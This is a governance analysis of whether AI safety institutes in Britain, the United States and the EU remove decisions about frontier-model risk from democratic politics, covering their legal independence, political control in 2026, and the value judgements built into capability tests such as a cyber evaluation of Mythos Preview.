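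The institutes may be insulated from some elected politicians but not others. Ministers control an institute if they can change its task, cut its budget or replace its leaders. Evidence that they have done so would refute the premise that the institute is insulated from them, and evidence that they tried and failed would confirm it. But a unit inside a ministry can obey its minister completely while Parliament learns very little about its work. In that case, the minister would be insulating the institute from the legislature, and critics would be wrong to blame the experts.

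Researchers could test the last premise by doing with AI what the newspaper study did with Covid. They could collect occasions when ministers were questioned about a model and count how often the ministers cited an institute's tests instead of defending a decision of their own. A high count would support the premise, especially if parliamentary questions and press coverage became narrower and more technical after the institute opened. The premise would look wrong if the institutes' publications led to hearings, hostile questions and demands for legislation. A short study could mislead, because the backlash may come later. Wamsley describes how populist parties on the left and right gained support by attacking policies that governments had left to experts.

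The SAGE case shows that politicians can depoliticize a decision even if the second and third premises are false. SAGE had no power to decide, and ministers were free to ignore it. So even if the full argument fails, a critic could still make the weaker charge that ministers use the institutes' tests as cover for choices that they or the companies have made. This would be a complaint about how ministers behave, and it would apply only where they actually do this. The UK institute refuses to declare any system safe, which makes its tests harder to use as cover because ministers have no such verdict to quote.

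### Who makes the charge

Few scholars seem to have applied this literature to AI governance or made the full case against the institutes. *Agentic AI* (2026) draws directly on Burnham and on Flinders and Buller, but it is about technology companies. In one of its cases, ad blocking, volunteers maintained the lists of advertisements to block between 2006 and 2011, and users could contest their choices. By the 2019–2024 period, Google and the advertising industry had settled many of those choices through industry standards and a new technical framework for browser extensions. The case suggests that the theory can apply to software, although no government handed over any decisions.

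*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related debate about technocracy, or rule by experts. The worry is that algorithms will make public decisions that citizens cannot understand or challenge. This worry is about governments that use AI to make decisions, and has little bearing on governments that employ people to test AI.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* comes closer to charging the institutes with depoliticization. It argues that efforts at global governance have implicitly accepted arbitrary limits on risk, set by people with an interest in developing and selling AI. If this is correct, the developers removed a political choice from public view, and the public bodies are at fault for letting them do it.

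Rost assesses the UK institute itself against six criteria from political theory, but does not draw on the literature on depoliticization. He gives his harshest rating, "failing", to the institute's power to correct anything, because it depends on developers' cooperation. He also rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. These criticisms are serious, but they count against the charge of depoliticization. The institute cannot stop a release, so it is unlikely to be settling decisions about frontier AI risk, and politicians keep changing its task, so it is not well insulated from them. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgements and that other analysts might score the borderline cases differently.

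### Pettit's defence

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that democracy needs some depoliticization. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he starts from the ideal that governments should decide by public argument about the common good, and describes how elections get in the way. For example, politicians have a personal stake in how the boundaries of their own constituencies are drawn, so many countries leave the task to an electoral commission. Parliament keeps ultimate control of the commission but does not direct its decisions.

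More provocatively, Pettit would give criminal sentencing policy to a commission that includes experts, represents the public, and judges each change by its total benefits and costs. However well a lenient system works, someone who could have been in prison will sooner or later commit a terrible crime. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked his opponent Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime that a prisoner, Willie Horton, committed while on temporary release. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but Dukakis looked soft on crime, and other politicians learned never to risk looking lenient.

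He also discusses a familiar problem with lobbying. If a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily.

Pettit's reasons apply quite well to AI, though he was not writing about it. A handful of companies have enormous sums at stake in the rules for frontier models, while the people a dangerous model might harm are scattered and mostly do not know they are at risk. A government that wants new data centres before an election is a poor judge of whether a model is too risky. After one frightening incident, the same government might restrict a whole class of useful models.

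Majone would have kept questions with winners and losers for elected politicians, but Pettit is willing to give even sentencing and the regulation of prostitution to arm's-length bodies. He would therefore not accept that politicians must decide about frontier risk themselves merely because it involves contested values.

The disagreement stems from different views of what democracy is for. Pettit concedes that moving power to unelected bodies is undemocratic if democracy exists to carry out the people's collective will. He prefers the view that democracy should make government act on the considerations that citizens accept, in common debate, as relevant to policy. Elections help because candidates compete to find policies that these considerations support. But a majority or a well-connected elite can also push through policies that these considerations do not support, so citizens also need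 ways to contest what the government does. He compares citizens to a newspaper's editors, who write few articles but can reject or amend any of them, and whose likely reactions influence what reporters submit. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen can give citizens some of this power, but only if politicians do not control them.

An AI institute could in principle belong to such a system, but the existing ones meet few of Pettit's conditions. The electoral commissions he describes work under strict guidelines that all political sides have had to accept, and they face an outcry if they cannot justify a decision. The UK institute has no such guidelines on acceptable risk, and people who think it has overlooked a danger often have no published results to examine.

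Pettit also uses "depoliticization" differently, to mean reducing the hands-on power of elected representatives, and he wants them to hand that power over openly. The ministers who said they were following the science kept their power and only disclaimed responsibility for using it. Pettit does not defend that in his article. If British ministers treated the institute's tests the same way, his argument would count against them, though it might also support giving the institute independence by statute.

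### How far the concept stretches

Depoliticization can also be defined so broadly that no government could avoid doing it. If a minister asks experts to test a model, a critic can say that she has turned a political question into a technical one. If she and the newspapers ignore the question, that is the societal form. If she says that no country can hold AI back, that is the discursive form. Wamsley notes that critics, including Burnham, have found the newer and wider versions of the concept all-encompassing.

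An AI safety institute depoliticizes decisions about risk if politicians answer less for the acceptable level of risk than they would if the institute did not exist. Consulting experts is not enough to meet this test. A transport minister can ask an engineer how much weight a bridge can carry and still defend in public what she spent on the safety margin. She would be depoliticizing the decision if she said that the engineer's figure had settled the budget.

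Nobody can observe that alternative directly, but the British government's unfulfilled plan to give the institute a statutory basis could be one source of indirect evidence. If ministers' papers or speeches showed that they had put off legislation because the institute's testing seemed to make it unnecessary, the charge would be much stronger. If they had put it off to please the companies or the US government, the institute would have had little to do with the delay.

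## How independent the institutes are

The third premise of the charge is that the institutes are insulated from elected control. Governments can insulate a public body by giving its head a long term of office, forbidding dismissal over policy, and funding the body through fees from the industry it oversees. If the premise is true, the institutes should either have protections like these or act as if they had them.

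### Gilardi's index

Formal independence is the protection from political control that statutes and rules give a body. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) measured it by adapting an index that economists had developed for central banks. The adapted index has 21 factual questions about a regulator's rules, and each answer is coded from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence).

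For example, a regulator scores 1 if its head's term is more than eight years, 0.60 if it is five years and 0 if there is no fixed term. On dismissal, it scores 1 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if the rules allow dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if there is no rule and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will.

Six items concern the head of the agency, and the same six apply to its management board. Four concern relations with government and parliament, four concern finance and organisation, and one concerns regulatory powers. Gilardi averages the items in each group and then averages the five groups:

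independence = (head + board + relations + finance + powers) / 5

The single item on powers therefore makes up a fifth of the total, and the rule on dismissing the head makes up a sixth of a fifth, or one-thirtieth. Gilardi accepts that any weighting is arbitrary and says he chose the simplest.

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. In the 2002 data, British scores ranged from 0.41 for the Food Standards Agency to 0.74 for Oftel, which regulated telephones.

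Electricity and telephone regulators were about twice as independent, on average, as regulators of food, medicines and the environment. Gilardi attributes this to the commitment problem. He also found signs of a more partisan motive. A government that expects to lose office can hand a policy to an independent regulator to make the policy harder for its opponents to change. One history of British telephone reform reports that Conservative leaders wanted regulators that Labour could not easily capture. The motive weakens if a party expects to be back in office soon, because the regulator would then constrain that party too.

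Neither motive did much to make the AI institutes independent. They test for dangers, so they are more like food safety regulators than electricity regulators, and they make no promises to investors about prices. The Biden administration had a reason to protect its new institute from a successor, since an election was a year away. But it created the institute by executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress's approval.

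### Scoring three of the institutes

The scores below are this report's own illustration, not Gilardi's, and others could reasonably code several items differently. None of the three bodies appears to have a management board with legal powers, so the table omits the group of items on management boards and averages the other four groups. Where no written rule gives the body a power, that power is scored as belonging to the ministry or the Commission.

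| Item | Scores 1 if | Scores 0 if | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head: term of office | Over 8 years | No fixed term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head: who appoints | The board | One or two ministers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Head: dismissal | Impossible | At the appointer's discretion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Head: other government posts | Forbidden | Allowed, or no rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
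| Head: reappointment | Forbidden | Allowed more than once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head: must be independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average for head* | | | *0.06* | *0.06* | *0.10* |
| Relations: independence formally stated | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relations: duties to the government | None | Fully accountable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relations: duties to parliament | None | Fully accountable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
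| Relations: who can overturn decisions | Nobody | The government, unconditionally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average for relations* | | | *0.25* | *0.25* | *0.25* |
| Finance: source of budget | Fees on industry | The government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance: control of budget | The agency | The government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance: internal organisation | The agency | The government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance: staffing | The agency | The government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
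| *Average for finance* | | | *0* | *0* | *0* |
| Powers: who regulates | The agency alone | The agency only advises | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **0.08** | **0.08** | **0.15** |

Even these totals are generous, because Gilardi scored independence as 0 where a ministry did the work and no separate authority existed, as is the case with the UK institute and the US centre.

Most of the two institutes' scores of 0.08 comes from the item on parliament. The index gives a higher score to a body that has no obligations to parliament, because a duty to report is a form of control, and no statute seems to put such a duty on either institute. Their ministers answer to the legislature for them. Counting that as full accountability to parliament would lower both scores to 0.01. The 0.33 for dismissal is also odd, because it reflects only the lack of a written rule.

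The zeros for staffing and internal organisation are the most doubtful, because the UK institute surely has some say in whom it hires and how it divides the work. Half marks on both items would raise its total to 0.14, still about a third of the Food Standards Agency's score.

Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* raises a more basic objection. Using data on 175 regulators around the world, it found that how an agency's leaders are appointed and how broad its powers are were unrelated to its formal independence. This makes sense for powers at least, since an agency that can fine companies may still be controlled by a minister. The AI Office's total is higher only because of these two items, and without them all three bodies score 0.11.

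The table is also slightly misleading about the AI Office, because it treats the Commission as the government. National governments nominate the Commission's members, the European Parliament approves them, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government.

On the same six items about the head, the Commission scores 0.60 for its five-year term, 0.75 for an appointment that involves both governments and parliament, and 1 each for the ban on other jobs and the requirement of independence. It scores 0 for reappointment. It also scores 0 for dismissal, because the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission over policy. The average is 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the head of the Office. A German minister who dislikes how the Office treats a company cannot order the Office to stop. The premise is therefore closer to the truth in Brussels than in London or Washington,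 but these rules insulate the Commission, and the Office's staff have little protection from their own superiors.

### Independence in practice

De facto independence is the freedom a body has in its daily work. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) defines it as the ability of a body to form its own preferences and act on them without much outside restriction. A regulator needs this freedom from the companies it regulates as well as from politicians. A body may do as it is told despite strong legal protection, and a minister may leave a body alone even when its legal protection is weak.

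Maggetti's indicators of a regulator's independence from politicians include how often people move between politics and the regulator, how partisan its appointments are, and how much politicians influence its budget and organisation. For independence from companies, he looks at moves between the regulator and the industry, how often the two are in contact, and whether the regulator has enough money to do its job.

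Maggetti found in 2007 that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence. In a comparison of 16 European regulators, a formal score 0.1 higher went with a de facto score only about 0.04 higher, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Differences in formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in de facto independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than its formal rules implied, and Sweden's was less independent.

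This finding is weaker evidence that the institutes are independent than it seems. All 16 regulators had substantial legal protection, with formal scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so the comparison cannot show how a body with a score near 0 behaves. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older regulators tend to be freer from politicians, but the oldest AI institute opened only in November 2023. What happened to the institutes in 2026 is better evidence than either index.

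### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the US centre, but dropped him within days. The department said it selected somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But the trade outlet MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says he held the job for four days.

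Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk".

If the reports are right, the objection to Burns probably had more to do with the political quarrel than with a conflict of interest. The only objection in the reports is his connection to Anthropic, though he had worked for OpenAI too. There is still a respectable case against putting a company's recent employee in charge of testing its models, and Maggetti would count such a move against a regulator's independence from industry.

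His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, left after about three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Axios' sources said Fall had resigned, and that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. People resign for many reasons, so Fall's departure is much weaker evidence of political control than Burns'. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

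That month, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The story is plausible but leaves unclear how much the arrangement changed. Reporting to an office could mean sending it a weekly summary or asking its permission before telling a developer about a flaw.

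The Associated Press did not name the office either. One candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump set up in October to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so if it is directing the centre, it is doing so on the president's authority alone.

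The centre has little legal independence, although the same Associated Press report called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". It is part of NIST, which is part of the department, and no statute protects its head or its findings. When Fall left, a department spokesperson said that NIST's director would "continue to oversee" the centre.

In 2024, National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, by the former Trump official Paul Winfree, objected that Congress had neither created the US AI Safety Institute nor appropriated any money for it. Winfree wrote that the institute had received $10 million from a federal fund meant for upgrading government technology. He called it an unaccountable regulator, but it had no power to regulate. His objection to its origins was stronger, because a body without a statute has no legal protection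 if a later president wants to change or close it.

Some people think the centre may gain from being closer to the White House. Its budget is small, and a director of NIST cannot easily get a cabinet secretary's attention. An office near the president could bring it more money and lead other agencies to take its findings seriously. According to Johnson, the White House had already given the centre's testing more prominence by the summer, to identify models that are a big advance in cyber capabilities.

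But this would probably reduce the centre's freedom. The critics in the Associated Press report fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts. She is asking for more insulation from politics, whereas the charge of depoliticization is that the institutes already have too much.

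Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, makes a complaint closer to the charge. He thinks the administration is presenting decisions about model safety as national security matters that require secrecy and executive discretion. The government's AI centre had also stopped publishing its research by then. If the White House is the one keeping that centre's work out of public argument, the third premise is false as far as the president is concerned.

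### Dependence on developers and on Washington

An institute free from ministers' control would still not be independent if a company could stop its work. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a US government agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Such an agency can buy the cars it tests, but an institute that wants to test a model before release has to ask the developer for it, and in Britain and the United States the developer can refuse.

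Developers also have other testers to choose from. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluation firms, and the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers use their own evaluators or hire outside ones. An institute that publishes harsh findings risks losing access to the next model to a friendlier tester, and that risk may influence its staff even if no developer mentions it.

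Gilardi and Maggetti expect a regulator with little independence from politicians to be largely independent of the companies it regulates, because an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters". The AI institutes may be an exception. The regulators in their comparison oversaw banking, telecoms and competition, where the law lets a regulator demand information. An institute without that power can depend on its minister for money and on the developer for models to test.

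The UK institute also depended on a foreign government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Anthropic was then keeping Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, according to a letter the institute published that month. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

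In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. According to The Indian Express, he credited conversations with the US government and added that a country reliant on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

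None of Gilardi's 21 items concerns a foreign government, because European electricity regulators didn't need US permission to do their work. Yet for a few weeks, a request from the White House may have limited the UK institute's work more than any British minister had. The June export controls on Fable 5 could have had a similar effect, because their reported wording covered all foreign nationals, which would include British testers.

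This dependence also ties the institute more closely to its ministers. Its directors can negotiate with a developer, but they need ministers to negotiate with the White House. Statutory independence would not change that unless the United States agreed to treat the institute differently.

The September letter suggests that the institute has some independence in practice. The institute used it to disclose a problem with access that ministers were reluctant to discuss, and its two directors wrote an open letter to the prime minister in November. But ministers may have approved both letters in advance, and two letters are too little evidence to outweigh the fact that the government funds the institute, appears to choose its leaders and moved it to another department in July.

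### What the law would allow

Parliament could make the UK institute independent at any time, and could later reverse that decision. It abolished the Financial Services Authority after the 2008 financial crisis, even though the regulator had strong independence both on paper and in practice. The EU and the United States face legal limits that are harder to change.

In the EU, the main limit on an institute's independence comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The European Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use, but may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate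 would then make policy in the institution's place and take over responsibility for it.

Lawyers have applied this Meroni doctrine to EU agencies ever since, although the court has relaxed it. In 2014 the court rejected a British challenge to an EU agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) during a crisis, because the legislation set conditions for using that power.

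An independent agency could therefore probably run tests and demand documents from AI developers, and it might even be able to restrict a model that crossed a risk threshold set in legislation. It would be much harder to defend letting the agency decide how much systemic risk Europe should accept, since the court objected to this kind of discretion in 1958. The doctrine is a good reason to keep the final decision with the Commission, but it does not explain why the testers work there too. For drugs, a separate body, the European Medicines Agency, assesses each product, and the Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation.

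The European Central Bank has far more discretion than the Meroni doctrine allows an ordinary agency, because the EU treaties give it powers directly. Giving an AI agency comparable discretion would probably require a treaty change.

In the United States, the obstacle to independence is the president's power to dismiss officials. For 90 years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let it protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal over policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's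 priorities.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower court. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and brings lawsuits. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

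The court's reasoning overlaps with the critique of depoliticization. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning from the 1780s that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In the majority's view, voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president can control it. Majone would reply that a president who can dismiss the agency's leaders at will cannot credibly promise what the agency will do after the next election.

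The court left some exceptions open. It acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and it did not decide whether the Federal Reserve is a special case. In a separate ruling the same day, it found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

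The ruling means that giving the US centre more power would probably make it less independent. Suppose Congress wrote the centre into law, as pending bills would do, and gave its director a fixed term and protection from dismissal. If the centre could also block a release or fine a developer, it would be enforcing the law much as the FTC does, and the protection would almost certainly be void. A centre that only tested models and reported the results would have a better argument that it exercises no executive power, although the court has not said exactly what counts as executive power. Its director might then be safe from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, but a developer could still ignore the finding.

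## Where measurement ends and political choice begins

The charge of depoliticization starts with the premises that decisions about frontier risk depend on contested values and that the institutes' work settles those decisions in practice. The second premise would be false if testers only took measurements and other people decided how to respond, but testers have to make several value judgements before they can report anything.

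### Choices inside a test

Somebody has to choose which harms to test for, and no measurement can show which choice is right. The UK institute's founding paper covered bias and manipulation as well as weapons and hacking, while the classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only hacking. Under that benchmark, the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify a model for review. Some harms are also much easier to test for than others. Testers can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but a gradual loss of trust in the news has no such clear endpoint.

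Testers also need a baseline. The UK institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it can compare new models with older ones and track how fast the technology is moving. A minister worried about one release might prefer to know what criminals could do with the model that they cannot already do with free ones. But that baseline rises whenever a company releases a more capable free model, so each small step in a long series can look harmless.

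The EU has partly accepted a baseline of this kind. In July 2025, the European Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, one way for a model to qualify as a "safe reference model" is to have been on the market before the Code was published. If a company's new model is no riskier than the reference, the company can skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the new model.

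A third choice is how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability with better prompts, more tools or more computing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a simulated network attack. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving at that limit and would probably have done better with more. Unlike a teenager, a foreign intelligence service could pay for more tokens, so the testers also chose which attacker to worry about when they set the budget.

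Finally, testers have to weigh false alarms against misses. Suppose a model is tolerable if it completes an attack 5 per cent of the time and dangerous if it does so 30 per cent of the time, and the testers have time for ten attempts.

| When the testers raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm about the tolerable model | Chance of missing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| After at least one completed attack | 40% | 3% |
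| After at least three completed attacks | 1% | 38% |

More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but testers often have little time before a release. Someone who runs a hospital's network would probably want the alarm raised after one completed attack, while someone waiting to use the model for research would want it raised only after three. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such choices, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence to declare a drug free of poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles sound.

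The UK institute avoided choosing an alarm rule by publishing the raw result, three completed attacks in ten. This is sensible, but it leaves the choice to readers, who may not notice that they are making one.

### Boundary work

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined how regulators deal with this mixture of evidence and values. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the committees of scientists that advise the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration. She used the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work" for the arguments people use to separate science from everything else.

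In regulation, arguments over whether a question is scientific or a matter of policy determine who decides it. If everybody agrees that it is scientific, it goes to scientific advisers, and if they agree that it is policy, it goes to officials who answer to the president and Congress. A company that expects the advisers to be sympathetic therefore has a reason to call the question scientific, and its opponents have a reason to call it political.

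One of her cases was Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the EPA proposed to ban it because animal studies suggested that it caused cancer. The agency dropped the ban after its scientific advisory panel judged the studies too weak. Alar stayed on sale until 1989, when a public outcry led the manufacturer to withdraw it from use on food. The panel's criticism of the studies was scientific, but whether they were too weak to justify a ban depends partly on whether growers or children should bear the risk while researchers do better studies.

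In Jasanoff's account, no line between science and policy exists before people negotiate it. She did not think that the advisers were cheating, or that regulators could solve the problem by drawing the line more carefully. Advisory committees kept their authority best when they could negotiate that line with the agency as they went along.

In their April report, the UK institute's staff wrote that they could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. They advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, but gave no advice about whether Anthropic should release the model. Both kinds of advice go beyond the test results, and the evidence does not make one technical and the other political. The institute gave only the security advice because ministers had told it in 2023 to stay out of release decisions.

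### Three completed attacks in ten

The simulated attack in the April test had 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

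The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model's true completion rate could be far from 30 per cent.

Deciding whether to release the model requires assumptions beyond this result, and the two used here are invented. The first is that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year with the model. The second is that only 1 per cent of the attacks that would have worked in the simulation lead to real damage, because real networks have defenders and the simulated one had none.

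incidents per year = 20 × completion rate × 0.01

| Completion rate | Incidents per year | Roughly one every | Within a tolerance of 1 in 100 years? | Within a tolerance of 1 in 10 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (bottom of the range) | 0.013 | 75 years | No | Yes |
| 30% (central estimate) | 0.06 | 17 years | No | Yes |
| 65% (top of the range) | 0.13 | 8 years | No | No |

A government that accepts at most one incident every hundred years would refuse the release whichever row is right. A government that accepts one every ten years would allow the release if the central estimate is right, but refuse it if the top of the range is right.

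Better measurement would not end this disagreement, because more test attempts cannot determine how much risk a government should accept. If the institute ran a thousand attempts and the model completed 300, the range would shrink to about 0.054 to 0.066 incidents a year. The strict government would still refuse the release, and the tolerant one would now allow it with confidence. The first premise of the charge requires this kind of disagreement.

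However, some disagreements that look like clashes of values are really about facts. If only 0.1 per cent of the attacks led to real damage, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and the strict government would then allow the release on the central estimate too. The institute can investigate that percentage, and plans to test models against networks with active defenders. The results could settle some of these disagreements.

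The tolerance also has to account for more than the number of incidents. An attack that closes a hospital is worse than one that takes down a shop's website. The abilities that enable these attacks also help defenders find flaws before criminals do, as the institute pointed out, so a government might accept more incidents in return for better defences.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On the invented assumptions, that gives 0.12 incidents a year, which is too many even for the tolerant government. Yet about a quarter of the time, two models with a true completion rate of 45 per cent would differ by at least as much as these two versions did. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had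 finished before, so it probably was more capable. But a government that always acts on the central estimate would have changed its mind within weeks, perhaps partly because of noise. A government that acts on the top of the range would have refused both versions. Choosing between those policies is another value judgement.

### Who chooses the tolerance

In Britain, AI developers decide what level of risk from their models is intolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could reduce it. They do this in documents usually called safety frameworks. The UK institute can help find out whether a model has reached a company's threshold, but the company can change the threshold, and British ministers have no legal power to reject it.

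European legislators wrote a threshold into the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold determines which companies have the heavier duties, but it does not limit how dangerous a model can be, because it measures the computing used in training rather than what the model can do.

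The threshold may also be going out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to use its powers to update the threshold or to let companies contest the presumption.

Under the Code, a developer sets its own limit on risk. It defines measurable levels of capability and explains which it considers acceptable. It then adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the model stays within the limit. Otherwise, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable. The developer must send the AI Office its framework and, before release, a report that justifies the decision.

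Unlike in Britain, the Office can challenge the company's reasons, and the Commission can fine the company. If the Commission often rejected developers' limits, it would gradually set Europe's tolerance for risk itself. Its enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time for that to happen.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Europe's clearest dispute about values in AI testing was over which risks companies must always assess. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear weapons, from "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights. Under the third draft, published in March 2025, companies could choose whether to assess the additional risks.

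In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without consent. A group of lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act called the change "dangerous, undemocratic", Fortune (2025) reported. They argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights, and that EU law reserves essential rules for the legislature. Their complaint resembles the court's objection in *Meroni* to wide discretion.

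There was a reasonable argument for excluding discrimination, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants. On a strict reading, discrimination is therefore a serious harm but not a systemic risk. This apparently technical classification would have removed a whole category of harm from the duties of the largest AI companies. The lawmakers did their own boundary work in reply by insisting that they had already settled the question politically. Commercial interests were also involved. Fortune reported that the leading American AI companies had recently stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act.

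The final Code was a compromise. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When they list other possible risks, they must also consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives discrimination and child sexual abuse material as examples. But each company decides whether its own model poses such a systemic risk.

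Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that he and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the final Code. They and three other members also protested about late changes. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the final draft, although most AI companies had reportedly received the full text. An industry association thought the Code still went beyond the Act.

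This episode only partly supports the charge. Experts took up a question that legislators thought they had answered, and Parliament never voted on the result. But politicians argued about it in public and regained some of what they had lost, so the Code does not seem to have taken the issue out of politics.

### The designation process in the United States

The American process gives much of the choice to one official. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also had to determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials.

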